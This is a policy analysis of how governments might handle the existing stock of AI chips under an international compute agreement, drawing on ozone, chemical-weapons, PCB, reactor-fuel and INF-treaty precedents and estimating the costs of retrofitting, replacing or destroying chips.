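A government could avoid searching for old chips by regulating only new ones, which would be much cheaper. Nearly all AI chips come from a handful of factories, so inspectors would deal with a few manufacturers instead of thousands of owners, and nobody would need compensation for chips they had already bought. Existing chips would run without restriction until they failed or their owners gave them up.

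The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best-documented attempt to do this worldwide. It restricts the production and trade of ozone-damaging chemicals, but it doesn't require owners to scrap equipment that contains them.

### Old chillers and old halon

In the early 1990s, large American buildings had about 80,000 chillers that used CFCs to supply cold water for air conditioning. In January 1997, a year after industrialised countries stopped making CFCs, 61,019 of these chillers (76%) still needed the chemicals, according to Dooley's *CFC chiller phaseout slower than expected* (1997). At least 56,000 remained in April 1998, Dooley reported in *CFCs widely used to cool buildings despite 28-month ban on production* (1998).

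Nine years after the ban, about 33,300 CFC chillers were still running. ACHR News' *Replacement, Conversion Of CFC Chillers Slower Than Expected* (2005) reported that owners had replaced or converted only 2,753 during 2004. At that pace, dealing with the rest would have taken another 12 years. ACHR News dates the original 80,000 to the end of 1995, but Dooley's date of 1992 is more plausible, because the later date would mean that owners got rid of 19,000 chillers in a single year and then slowed down sharply.

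Owners had little reason to replace their CFC chillers quickly. *CFC chiller phaseout slows*, in ACHR News, explains that they could legally refill old chillers with CFCs recovered from other machines, as long as the gas had been purified to an industry standard. IIR's *Non-CFC chillers* partly attributes the delay to federal tax law, which spread the deduction for a chiller's cost over 39 years.

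For a later group of refrigerants, the US government went further and let companies keep supplying old equipment. From 2010, American companies could not make or import HCFC-22 for new equipment, but they could still do so for servicing existing equipment until 2020, according to the *HCFC Report*.

Halon 1301, a gas that puts out fires without damaging electronics, has lasted even longer. Industrialised countries stopped making it in 1994 and the rest of the world in 2010, according to Lieb's *Halon Sustainment*. Users could apply for permission to make more for essential purposes, but before the 1994 deadline a committee of the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) found that no application met the criteria, because recycled and stockpiled halon would be enough.

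The table shows how much was left in later years, using figures from UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026).

| Year of estimate | Total halon 1301 (tonnes) | Available for reuse (tonnes) | When the available stock should run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 42,000 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 37,750 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 34,310 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | About 31,000 | 4,170–8,592 | 2031–2039 |

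The total amount of halon has fallen by less than 3% a year since 2015, while the available part has shrunk by roughly half to three-quarters. Most halon is in systems whose owners still depend on it. When one of these systems leaks or goes off, the owner usually refills it from the available stock, so that stock shrinks while the installed amount barely changes.

Scarcity has also made owners more careful to keep what they have. An earlier study predicted that shipbreaking would yield 200 to 300 tonnes a year, but yards in Bangladesh and India reported only 22 tonnes over three years. UNEP found that shipowners often remove the cylinders before a ship is scrapped to use as spares on their other ships, and that thieves take some.

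Thirty years after the first production bans, aircraft makers still have no approved replacement for halon 1301 in engines and cargo holds, and in 2025 officials were trying to protect the old stock. That year the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization raised the possibility of applying for permission to make more. In September the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about projects that destroyed halon 1301 in return for carbon credits, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *The carbon credit scheme that nearly erased Halon-1301 fire suppression agent stocks* (2025).

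By contrast, the European Union ordered owners in the early 2000s to decommission their halon systems and extinguishers, with exceptions for critical uses such as aircraft. According to EPA (2015), the order created uncertainty about the price and supply of recycled halon in the United States.

### What the treaty left behind

The treaty worked well without a removal order because it was meant to stop new chemicals from continually entering the air. But old equipment still did a lot of damage. Emissions from the remaining CFC sources between 2000 and 2020 had the same warming effect as 25 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Inside Climate News' *Long Phased-Out Refrigeration and Insulation Chemicals Still Widely in Use*.

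The amount left in equipment is still uncertain. Lickley, Daniel and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian assessment of chlorofluorocarbon (CFC), hydrochlorofluorocarbon (HCFC) and halon banks*, combined production reports and leak rates with measurements of the gases in the air. They concluded that old equipment probably held more than earlier assessments estimated, because factories had made more than countries reported. Their median estimates were 24% higher for halon 1301 and 50% higher for halon 1211, a related gas used in portable extinguishers.

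UNEP's *Report of the Fire Suppression Technical Options Committee* (2022) estimated that about 35,000 tonnes of halon 1301 remained, while a calculation from air measurements gave only 26,250 to 27,500 tonnes. This gap, after decades of official reporting, suggests that governments shouldn't assume they will know how many old chips are left. AI chips don't release anything that scientists could measure in the air, so an undercount of production would be harder to discover.

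A leaking chiller does its damage as its refrigerant escapes, whereas a chip that fails permanently can do no further harm. But a working chip, unlike a leaking chiller, never needs a refill, so a shortage of new chips wouldn't stop it.

### How long AI chips last

Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, so nobody yet knows how many will still work after ten years. Some of the best public evidence on early failures comes from Meta, which in 2024 described 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs interrupted the work 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. At that rate, a year of training would have about one interruption for every 11 chips.

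The rate of permanent failure was probably lower, because a restart or repair can return a chip to service. It may also rise as chips age. Google was still running TPUs that were seven or eight years old at full capacity in 2025, according to the research firm Alpine Macro, quoted in *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma 2025). This shows that AI chips can last that long, but Google hasn't said how many failed before reaching that age.

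A chip can stop being profitable long before it breaks. Companies allow for this through depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. In 2025 Microsoft and Google spread the cost of servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that these periods were too long, and estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Alpine Macro disagreed, pointing out that better software had made Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as at its launch. It also expected continued demand from China, partly through the black market, and strong demand for inference, where a larger number of old chips can often substitute for the newest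 ones.

Rental prices support both sides to some extent. An H100 rented for about $2 an hour in 2025, roughly half its price two years earlier, or less. But the cloud company CoreWeave said that year that when a contract for a group of H100s ended, it quickly rented them out again at about 95% of the original price. CoreWeave had borrowed heavily to buy chips, so it had an interest in showing that old ones held their value.

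This dispute is about profits, and the chips will still run even if Burry is right. Low profits could make large owners give them up sooner, especially where electricity is short. A data centre with a fixed power supply may earn more by replacing a working chip with a more efficient one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the AI chips sold by early 2026 would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City.

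The old chip would then probably go to a buyer with cheaper electricity or less money. That could be worse for a government than if the original owner had kept it, because chips are much harder to find once hundreds of small companies have bought them second-hand. Rapid obsolescence would therefore help only if large owners had to destroy or register the chips they no longer wanted.

### How quickly old chips become a small share

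If the world's AI computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year, the chips that existed at the start will make up 1/g^t of the total after t years, assuming none fail. If capacity triples every year, their share after three years is 1/27, or 3.7%. At the latest growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, their share after three years is 5.7%.

The table also shows the result if 9% of chips fail permanently each year. The last row assumes that governments freeze production at about the 2026 level, roughly 30 million H100-equivalents a year, when owners already have about 50 million.

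| Growth of total capacity | Old chips' share after 3 years | With 9% failing each year | Share after 5 years | With 9% failing each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold a year | 3.7% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 2.6-fold a year | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Production frozen | 36% | 31% | 25% | 20% |

Old chips become a tiny share of the total only if governments let companies make enormous numbers of new ones, because failures reduce that share very little. If governments stopped production completely, old chips would remain 100% of the total. The stricter the controls on new chips, the more important the old ones become, as happened with halon.

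A later start date would also exempt more chips, because the rule would not cover any sold before it took effect. If the unregulated stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would rise from 50 million to 130 million H100-equivalents after a one-year delay, and to nearly 340 million after two years. A government that waited several years for better security features could exempt far more chips than exist today.

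### What the old chips could still do

Old chips can do just as much even as their share of the total shrinks. If 9% fail each year, 50 million H100-equivalents fall to 38 million after three years and 31 million after five. Even if 20% fail or go to scrap each year, 26 million remain after three years and 16 million after five.

Meanwhile, better algorithms make each remaining chip more useful. If they keep cutting the computation needed for a given task threefold a year, the 38 million H100-equivalents left after three years could do as much as about a billion using today's methods. At the higher failure rate, the remaining chips could do as much as about 700 million. Two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel out the improvement in algorithms.

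Scher and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their limit on unmonitored clusters. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about five after one year, below two after two years, and below one within three years. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

Progress might also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation 7.2-fold. At the usual pace, a reduction that size would take nearly two years. A similar advance could make many exempted chips dangerous at once, with little warning.

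The threefold rate is a historical average, and it may not hold for small clusters, which also need enough memory and fast connections. But even if algorithms stopped improving, the old stock would take about 24 years to lose nine-tenths of its capacity at a failure rate of 9% a year, or about ten years at 20%.

### Share or absolute number?

Whether old chips matter depends on what a policy is trying to prevent. Aarne and Petrie, who think it is probably enough to govern the most advanced systems, are concerned with who leads. For that purpose, the old chips' share of the total is the better measure. If the United States wants to stay ahead of a rival, or to ensure that the most capable models come from developers who follow safety rules, it can mostly ignore chips that will soon be under 1% of the total. A developer that relied on them would fall further behind each year.

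Scher and colleagues want to stop anyone from reaching a particular level of AI ability, so the absolute number of chips matters more. One per cent of today's stock is 500,000 H100-equivalents. Linked together, they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over two days, which is a hundred times the draft agreement's training limit. If the resulting model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous even if another company had a better one.

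The two sides disagree partly about defence. Aarne and Petrie expect the leaders to use their advantage to protect everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be much cheaper than the defences against them, and that even good defences could arrive too late. The less someone trusts the defences, the more reason they have to find the old chips rather than tolerate a large stock of them.

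Old chips could also cause trouble even if nobody used them. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A few hundred thousand missing chips would hardly change either side's plans in a race, but under an agreement to halt, they could be enough to start a secret project. Each government would therefore have a reason to prepare one of its own.

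Old chips scattered across many places are less dangerous than the same number in one cluster, but the difference may shrink. Ma describes a note from Yardeni Research about networks that link unused chips in homes, offices and universities. Such networks are slower than a single data centre, and Yardeni couldn't say how many chips they included. If they became good enough for large training runs, the owner of a few exempted chips could contribute to a forbidden project without moving them.

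If a government only wants to delay dangerous AI for a few years, controlling new chips would be enough if the necessary training run were too big for any cluster that someone could build from the old ones. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis thought in 2025 that this might be true. Since then the stock has grown several-fold, and a million H100-equivalents could perform about 3 × 10^28 operations in a year. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence, so a government that exempted the old chips would be betting that it isn't.

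## How long have worldwide retirements taken?

A government that refused to make that bet would need existing chips retired in every country that has many of them. States have retired dangerous equipment together before, with uneven results. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles in three years, on schedule. The countries that declared chemical weapons finished destroying them 16 years late. A programme to retire toxic electrical equipment is still unfinished after 22 years, and one for reactors that run on weapons-usable uranium is unfinished after 48.

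### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes. Russia had roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

Albania, South Korea and India had small stocks of chemical weapons and finished destroying them by 2009. Russia and the United States missed both the original deadline of April 2007 and the extended one of April 2012, the latest that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. By then the United States had destroyed about 90% of its stock and Russia about 60%, and the other members let them continue on their own timetables. Russia finished in 2017. The United States, which had promised to finish by 30 September 2023 (Israel National News), destroyed its last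 munition that July. The convention's inspectorate confirmed the same day that no declared stockpile remained (OPCW, 2023).

Congress had ordered the destruction in 1985, before the convention existed. The US Army estimated then that the work would cost $1.7 billion and finish by 1994. It cost about $40 billion, or well over $1 million a tonne. Inflation and later additions to the programme explain some of the increase. Much of the delay came from disputes over how and where to destroy the weapons. People living near the depots feared the smoke from incinerators. Federal law also stopped the Army from moving the weapons to another state, so it had to build a plant at every depot. Congress insisted on alternatives to incineration at the last two depots, in Colorado and Kentucky. These held only about a tenth of the stock but finished 11 years after the others. The Kentucky plant took four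 years to destroy some 500 tonnes, according to an AFP report in SpaceWar.

Counting the weapons was much quicker than destroying them. Each member had to declare its stocks within 30 days of joining, and inspectors then checked the depots against the declaration. Inspectors stayed at each destruction plant while it was running, where they matched incoming munitions against the inventory, watched the destruction on cameras and took samples. The two largest owners could therefore take decades to destroy their declared weapons without inspectors losing track of them.

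Inspectors had far less success with weapons that states didn't declare. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, but after the 2011 revolution its new government revealed hidden shells filled with mustard agent. Syria joined in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes. By June 2014, during a civil war, it had shipped out all 1,300 tonnes it had declared, but international investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in March 2018, less than six months after inspectors had certified that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Russia denied the accusation.

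### PCBs in electrical equipment

Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) are toxic, long-lasting oils used mainly in electrical transformers and capacitors. Factories made more than 1.3 million tonnes between 1930 and 1993. *Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) reports that dilution and careless handling turned this into about 17 million tonnes of contaminated equipment and waste.

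The Stockholm Convention, in force since 2004, sets targets for its members to take PCB equipment out of use by 2025 and to manage the waste safely by 2028. The obligation is weak because members only have to make "determined efforts" to meet either target (Harte, 2025, *Environmentally sound management of remaining PCBs*).

The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2016 that countries had eliminated 17% of the material and were eliminating about 200,000 tonnes a year. At that pace, eliminating the remaining 14 million tonnes would take 70 years. Meeting the 2028 target would have required about a million tonnes a year. Melymuk and colleagues judged that at most 30% of countries were on track. In April 2025, Earth Negotiations Bulletin gave the same share and said both goals seemed out of reach. The first deadline passed at the end of 2025, but members won't review progress until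 2027, so there is no official figure for how many met it.

The share of PCBs eliminated also depends on which total is used. The Stockholm Convention's *Progress towards PCB Elimination* lists 581,240 tonnes of waste disposed of by 2020 and 639,057 tonnes in national inventories. If the inventories show what was left, members had disposed of 48% of the PCBs they knew about. The 17% figure is lower, presumably because its total includes the large amount of material that nobody has listed.

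Poorer countries are furthest behind, and many don't know what equipment they have. Melymuk and colleagues found that 42% of the countries that had submitted reports had only partial or preliminary inventories. Many of these inventories covered only transformers, or only the public electricity company's equipment. Some utilities can't or won't give a full account of their equipment, according to *Accelerating progress with electricity upgrades* (2025), an article by the Global Environment Facility, which funds much of this work.

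Funding is also short. Disposal projects backed by the fund have cost about $5,000 a tonne, including training and administration. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* puts the cost of disposal worldwide at $14–70 billion, assuming $1,000 to $5,000 a tonne. The fund's newest programme has $43.8 million in grants and $163 million from partners to eliminate 8,750 tonnes in six African countries, according to BRS Secretariat's *Global Environment Facility approves landmark USD 206.8 million programme to eliminate PCBs* (2024). Those 8,750 tonnes are less than 0.1% of the material left in 2016.

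Harte (2024) notes in *Towards the 2025 and 2028 targets on PCB elimination* that only 41 countries have reported having their own capacity to dispose of PCBs. The others have to export their waste to plants with little spare capacity, and shipping prices are rising. Of the roughly 333,000 tonnes that countries reported destroying at home, Africa accounts for 1,088.

Some owners have evaded the rules. In the Dominican Republic, transformer workshops diluted the oil until it met the legal limit and sold what they had drained off. In Malawi, somebody poured the oil onto the ground before officials could test it.

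A rich country with a firm law can do much better. Toronto had 455 sites with PCBs in 2006. Canada set legal deadlines in 2008 and sent inspectors to check, and by 2016 the city had seven sites and less than 1% of the original quantity. The United States never joined the convention and has no national deadline. Its register lists 20,130 PCB transformers for 1998–2018, but disposal records for the same years show that owners got rid of more than 180,000. Melymuk and colleagues calculate that the pure PCBs in registered American transformers fell by only about 3% in some 15 years. The true change could be quite different because the register is so incomplete.

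### Research reactors

Many research reactors were built to run on highly enriched uranium, in which at least 20% of the atoms are the type that splits easily. Some use uranium enriched to about 90%, which is suitable for a bomb. Since 1978 the US Department of Energy has helped operators around the world switch to fuel enriched to less than 20%, which is not practical for weapons.

A reactor at Kyoto University recently became the 111th that the programme had converted or confirmed as shut down, according to NNSA, the American agency in charge. The number of reactors may be slightly lower, because an earlier total of 109 in NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* included five plants that make medical isotopes. By 2014 the programme had dealt with 88 of the roughly 200 reactors it had identified, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched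 Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). It has now dealt with a little over half, recently at about two a year.

Only some of the reactors in the total were converted. Physics Today's *Reactor conversions need time not more money* counted 68 conversions shortly before March 2018. The other reactors had closed, and those that would probably have closed anyway because of their age are cases of attrition.

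The main technical problem is the substitute fuel. To supply the same number of easily split atoms, a reactor needs nearly five times as much uranium if it is enriched to just under 20% instead of 93%. In a powerful reactor with a small core, that uranium has to fit into almost the same space. Six American reactors are waiting for a dense alloy of uranium and molybdenum. NNSA has sent the nuclear regulator a preliminary report on the alloy, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Physics Today gave 2032 as the planned date for converting the last of the six.

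Russia is the largest holdout, with more than 40% of the world's remaining reactors of this kind when the National Academies studied them in 2016. Nuclear Engineering International describes its obstacles to conversion as non-technical. The Russian government doesn't consider conversion a priority, so a better fuel wouldn't be enough to persuade it.

### The missiles that went on time

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It took effect on 1 June 1988 and set deadlines of 18 months for the shorter-range missiles and three years for the others. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). Including launchers and other equipment, they eliminated 7,771 items, according to the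 US government's International Information Programs. The Soviet Union eliminated its last launchers and transport vehicles covered by the treaty on 28 May 1991, four days before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Before the treaty took effect, each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspections began 30 days after it took effect and covered 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones, according to FAS. Inspectors checked the lists, then watched crews crush, burn or blow up the missiles. They kept returning for another ten years to check that neither side had rebuilt its force. By June 1994 the two countries had carried out about 1,300 inspections of all kinds, according to FAS.

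The treaty let each side remove and keep a missile's nuclear warheads and guidance systems before destroying the missile, so neither side had to dispose of any plutonium, which would have been the hardest part of the job.

In 1990 it emerged that the Soviet Union had given dozens of the banned SS-23 missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which weren't parties to the treaty. The last of these, in Bulgaria, weren't destroyed until 2002.

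### Planned and actual times

| Programme | Items | Owners | States | Planned time | Actual time | Share completed | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 72,304 tonnes | Governments | 193 members, 8 with declared stocks | 10 years | 26 years | 100% of declared stocks | Disputes over destruction plants, and money in Russia |
| PCBs | About 17 million tonnes | Utilities, factories, building owners | 185 parties in 2022 | 21 years to end use, 24 for safe disposal | Unfinished after 22 years | 17% by 2016 | Poor inventories, money, few disposal plants |
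| Research reactors | About 200 | Universities, laboratories, governments | Dozens | No binding deadline | Unfinished after 48 years | A little over half | Substitute fuel, and Russia's reluctance |
| INF missiles | 2,692 | Two armed forces | 2 | 3 years | 3 years | 100% of declared missiles | None |

These times also leave out the years spent negotiating the treaties and bringing them into force. Talks on the missiles began in 1981, and the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force more than four years after states began signing it.

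### Could AI chips be faster?

The draft agreement for AI chips allows between one day and two years, depending on the size of the cluster. That is much shorter than the times in the table, but inspectors would mostly find, register and guard chips, not destroy them, so the schedule is better compared with the first stage of the earlier treaties. Declaring and checking the missiles took about three months after the treaty took effect.

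Supporters of a quick schedule can also point out that large data centres are easy to find and that inspectors could seal them first. In the summer of 1988, American and Soviet teams made about 150 initial missile inspections in 60 days, or two to three a day. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, between 335 and 1,325 known data centres have enough power for the clusters that would have to be watched on day 1 under the draft. At roughly the 1988 pace, visiting them all would take 4.5 to 18 months.

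Many of those data centres contain few AI chips, and governments could send far more inspectors than they did in 1988. Police could also guard a site until inspectors arrived. But governments would have to recruit and train the inspectors beforehand. The United States set up its missile inspection agency about six months before the first visit. Scher and colleagues likewise expect states to train staff, prepare secure buildings and track clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before their proposed agreement takes effect. They also hope AI companies will install cameras and other monitoring equipment early, so that inspectors only have to check it.

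Destroying chips has the advantage of producing no hazardous waste. An industrial shredder can do it, and few people would object to having one nearby. Chips would therefore avoid the main cause of the American delay in destroying chemical weapons and one of the three main obstacles to retiring PCBs. Replacing them would still depend on a secure chip that nobody yet sells, much as the reactor programme depends on a fuel that isn't ready.

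There are also far more chips than missiles. Inspectors dealt with about seven treaty items a day over three years. To register the roughly 20 million AI chips that companies had sold by the end of 2025 within two years, they would have to register about 27,000 a day. Inspectors would have to scan whole racks and check samples, and accept that they might miss some chips.

The owners' motives are a more serious difference. The US government called its chemical weapons obsolete in an editorial published by VOA, and neither nerve gas nor missiles earned their owners any money. PCB transformers do useful work, and utilities are often reluctant to replace them or can't afford to. An H100 could earn about $10,000 a year at 2025 rental prices, so its owner would gain from every month of delay. Large companies probably wouldn't hide their data centres, but they could afford to spend years in court.

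Chips are also much easier to hide than missiles. An SS-20 was about 16 metres long and needed a special vehicle and a trained crew, while 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. States have hidden missiles and chemical weapons from inspectors, even though inspectors had more to look for.

A well-prepared coalition could plausibly have guards at the largest sites within days and finish checking those sites within a few months. Two years looks optimistic for the smallest clusters. Toronto needed most of a decade to clear 455 sites, even with good records, a firm law and owners who gained little by cheating. Governments would treat dangerous AI as more urgent than old electrical transformers, which should speed up the work. But they would also be looking for owners who didn't want to be found.

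### When one state stays out

Destroying 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons made the world safer, though some danger remains because Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Partial retirement of PCBs and reactor fuel also helps. Each transformer that Canada removes prevents some pollution, whatever the United States does, and each reactor converted outside Russia leaves thieves one fewer place to steal uranium.

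Preventing a forbidden training run is different, because a state with a small share of the world's chips could still carry one out. A state with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have only about 0.2% of the stock projected for the end of 2026, so compliance could reach 99.8% without it. That state could still perform 10^26 operations, a hundred times the draft agreement's limit, in 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries that nobody enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

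A state outside an agreement can also weaken its members' commitment. The INF Treaty never bound China, which built a large force of the missiles that the two parties had given up. The United States accused Russia of cheating when it withdrew in 2019, but American officials also complained about China's missiles. Members of a chip agreement would have stronger reasons to leave, since they would give up income as well as security while an outsider kept both.

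The draft agreement relies on pressure, starting with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, it would allow members to sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The threat of force brought Syria into the Chemical Weapons Convention, though Syria's declaration was still dishonest. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Attacking the data centres of a state that already has nuclear weapons could start a war far worse than most of the harms the agreement is meant to prevent.

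Scher and colleagues also mention two ways to make leaving the agreement harder, though both require a state to join first. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's clusters that could shut them down permanently. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate the equipment if its owner withdrew.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, needs a special arrangement because many states don't recognise it. Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States.

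How much one country's refusal matters depends largely on whether it can supply itself. Nearly all the reactors outside Russia that used Russian fuel have converted from highly enriched uranium, partly because suppliers stopped sending it and took the old fuel back. Foreign suppliers have had little influence over Russia, which makes its own reactor fuel. A coalition could similarly put pressure on a country that imports all its AI chips, although the chips already there would keep running. It would have much less influence over China, which makes its own.

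## What would it cost to replace or disable the world's AI chips?

Attaching a monitoring device to every AI chip in the world would cost roughly $35 billion. Replacing all the chips with secure ones, or buying and destroying the existing ones, would cost roughly $900 billion to $1 trillion. These estimates combine Epoch AI's figures for sales and prices with guesses about labour, devices and inspection, and the true costs could easily be half or double.

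### The price of computing capacity

An H100 sold for about $25,000 to $30,000 in 2025, but multiplying that price by the number of H100-equivalents in the world would greatly overstate the total, because newer chips provide the same capacity for less. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* lists a typical price and a capacity for each chip model, which together give a price per H100-equivalent.

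| Chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | $17,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | $5,900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | $26,000 |

Google's chips look especially cheap because Google designs them itself and pays only its suppliers, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit. Across all the chip models in the data, companies bought about 3.9 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025 for about $51 billion, or $13,000 each, which is the middle price in the estimate.

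That price may already be too high. Epoch AI finds that the computation a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years, a trend that would bring the price down to about $9,000 by December 2026. But memory has been scarce and buyers want more chips than they can get, so the high case uses $17,000, the price for a B300.

The price of new capacity also limits what old chips are worth. Unless new chips are unavailable, someone who paid $30,000 for an H100 in 2023 can't expect to resell it for much more than $13,000 if the same capacity costs that much new.

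### The other inputs

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity (million H100-equivalents) | 40 | 50 | 60 | Sales to mid-2026, projected to December |
| Physical chips (millions) | 30 | 35 | 40 | Sales to end of 2025, then about two H100-equivalents per chip |
| New chips, per H100-equivalent | $9,000 | $13,000 | $17,000 | Prices in late 2025 |
| Servers and networking, added to chip price | 10% | 38% | 60% | Server prices and Nvidia's revenue, 2023–2025 |
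| Value of a used chip relative to new | 60% | 80% | 100% | Companies' accounting periods, 2025 |
| Rent per H100-equivalent per hour | $1.00 | $1.50 | $2.50 | Prices in 2024, adjusted |
| Monitoring device, per chip | $125 | $500 | $2,000 | Guess |
| Labour, per chip | $50 | $100 | $500 | Guess |
| Days offline for a retrofit | 1 | 3 | 14 | Guess |
| Days offline for a replacement | 3 | 14 | 60 | Guess |
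| Disposal, per chip | $20 | $50 | $200 | Guess |
| Inspection and administration, per year | $0.6 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion | Guess |
| Empty buildings, per H100-equivalent | $0 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Guess based on building costs |

*Servers and networking.* Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete eight-chip H100 server sells for 38% more than its chips. Linking servers into a cluster costs extra. Nvidia's networking sales were about 18% of its computing sales in the first nine months of its 2026 financial year, so the high case adds 60% to the price of the chips to cover both servers and networking. The low case assumes engineers could fit secure chips into existing servers, which seems optimistic because Nvidia now sells most of its chips in racks of 72.

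The 38% may be too low. At that rate, chips and servers would have cost about $260 billion in 2025, but the research firm IDC put that year's AI infrastructure investment at $318 billion, according to the newsletter *Weekly*. However, IDC may also have counted other equipment.

Because AI computing capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, the average unit is about a year old. Companies expect servers to last five or six years, so a year-old chip should have around 80% of its useful life left.

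If every AI chip in the world stopped for a day, owners would lose about $1.3 billion in income in the middle case, which assumes that customers rent each chip 70% of the time at $1.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic paid $1.50 to $2.50 in 2024. The middle case uses the bottom of that range because newer chips provide capacity more cheaply.

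*Devices.* Nobody sells the device that a retrofit would need, so its price is the least certain number in the table. The middle estimate is $4,000 for each eight-chip server. The labour cost assumes that a technician spends a day on each server, at $100 an hour including overheads.

Inspection would cost $2 billion a year with ten people at each of 1,000 large sites, at $200,000 per person. That is more than four times the International Atomic Energy Agency's regular budget of just over €400 million. The estimate covers five years of inspection if the chips keep running and two if they don't.

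*Buildings.* A data centre is worth much less without its chips. The high case assumes that each H100-equivalent needs about a kilowatt, that the building, power supply and cooling cost $10 million per megawatt, and that nobody finds another use for them. The middle case assumes that owners recover half of that cost.

### The cost of each programme

The table gives the middle estimate for each component, in billions of dollars.

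| Component | Retrofit every chip | Replace every chip | Buy and destroy every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices or chips | 17.5 | 650 | 520 |
| Servers and networking | – | 247 | 198 |
| Empty buildings | – | – | 250 |
| Labour | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Lost income during the work | 3.8 | 17.6 | – |
| Disposal | – | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Inspection and administration | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| **Middle total** | **35** | **930** | **977** |
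| Low total | 9 | 403 | 241 |
| High total | 175 | 1,851 | 2,276 |

Monitoring without a device would cost even less, at about $10 billion for five years of inspectors. But it would work only if the inspectors could tell what the chips were doing.

The low and high totals assume that every input is favourable or unfavourable at once, which is unlikely. Changing one input at a time is more informative. For a replacement, lowering the chip price to $9,000 or raising it to $17,000 changes the middle total by $276 billion. The size of the installed base changes it by about $180 billion either way, and the cost of servers and networking by a similar amount. Two months offline instead of two weeks would add $58 billion. Nothing else adds more than about $30 billion, so better estimates of labour or shredding would hardly help.

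The cost of a retrofit depends most on the price of the device. At $2,000 per chip, the total rises from $35 billion to about $87 billion, still less than a tenth of the cost of a replacement. The largest uncertainty in the cost of a buyout is the value of the empty buildings.

The replacement figure somewhat overstates owners' losses, because they would get a new chip in exchange for a year-old one. The extra year of use is worth about a fifth of the hardware's cost, or $180 billion. The operators and Strand Consult disagreed about much the same issue when they estimated the cost of removing Huawei equipment.

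The buyout figure leaves out a larger loss, the value of the chips' services to customers. It already covers the owners' lost income, because a fair price for a chip reflects the income its owner expects. At the middle rent, customers pay about $460 billion a year to use the world's chips, and they presumably value the services at more than that. Destroying the chips would therefore cost the economy far more than $977 billion over several years. Retrofits and replacements would avoid most of this loss.

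### Who gets the money for new chips

Much of the $650 billion for new chips would be profit for their designers. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $37,000. At production cost, 50 million H100-equivalents of new capacity would cost about $127 billion. Designers also have to pay for research, so governments couldn't expect to pay that little for long. But governments would be buying in enormous quantities and could allow designers to sell chips only if they cooperated. Negotiating the price could save more than all the programme's other cost-cutting measures combined.

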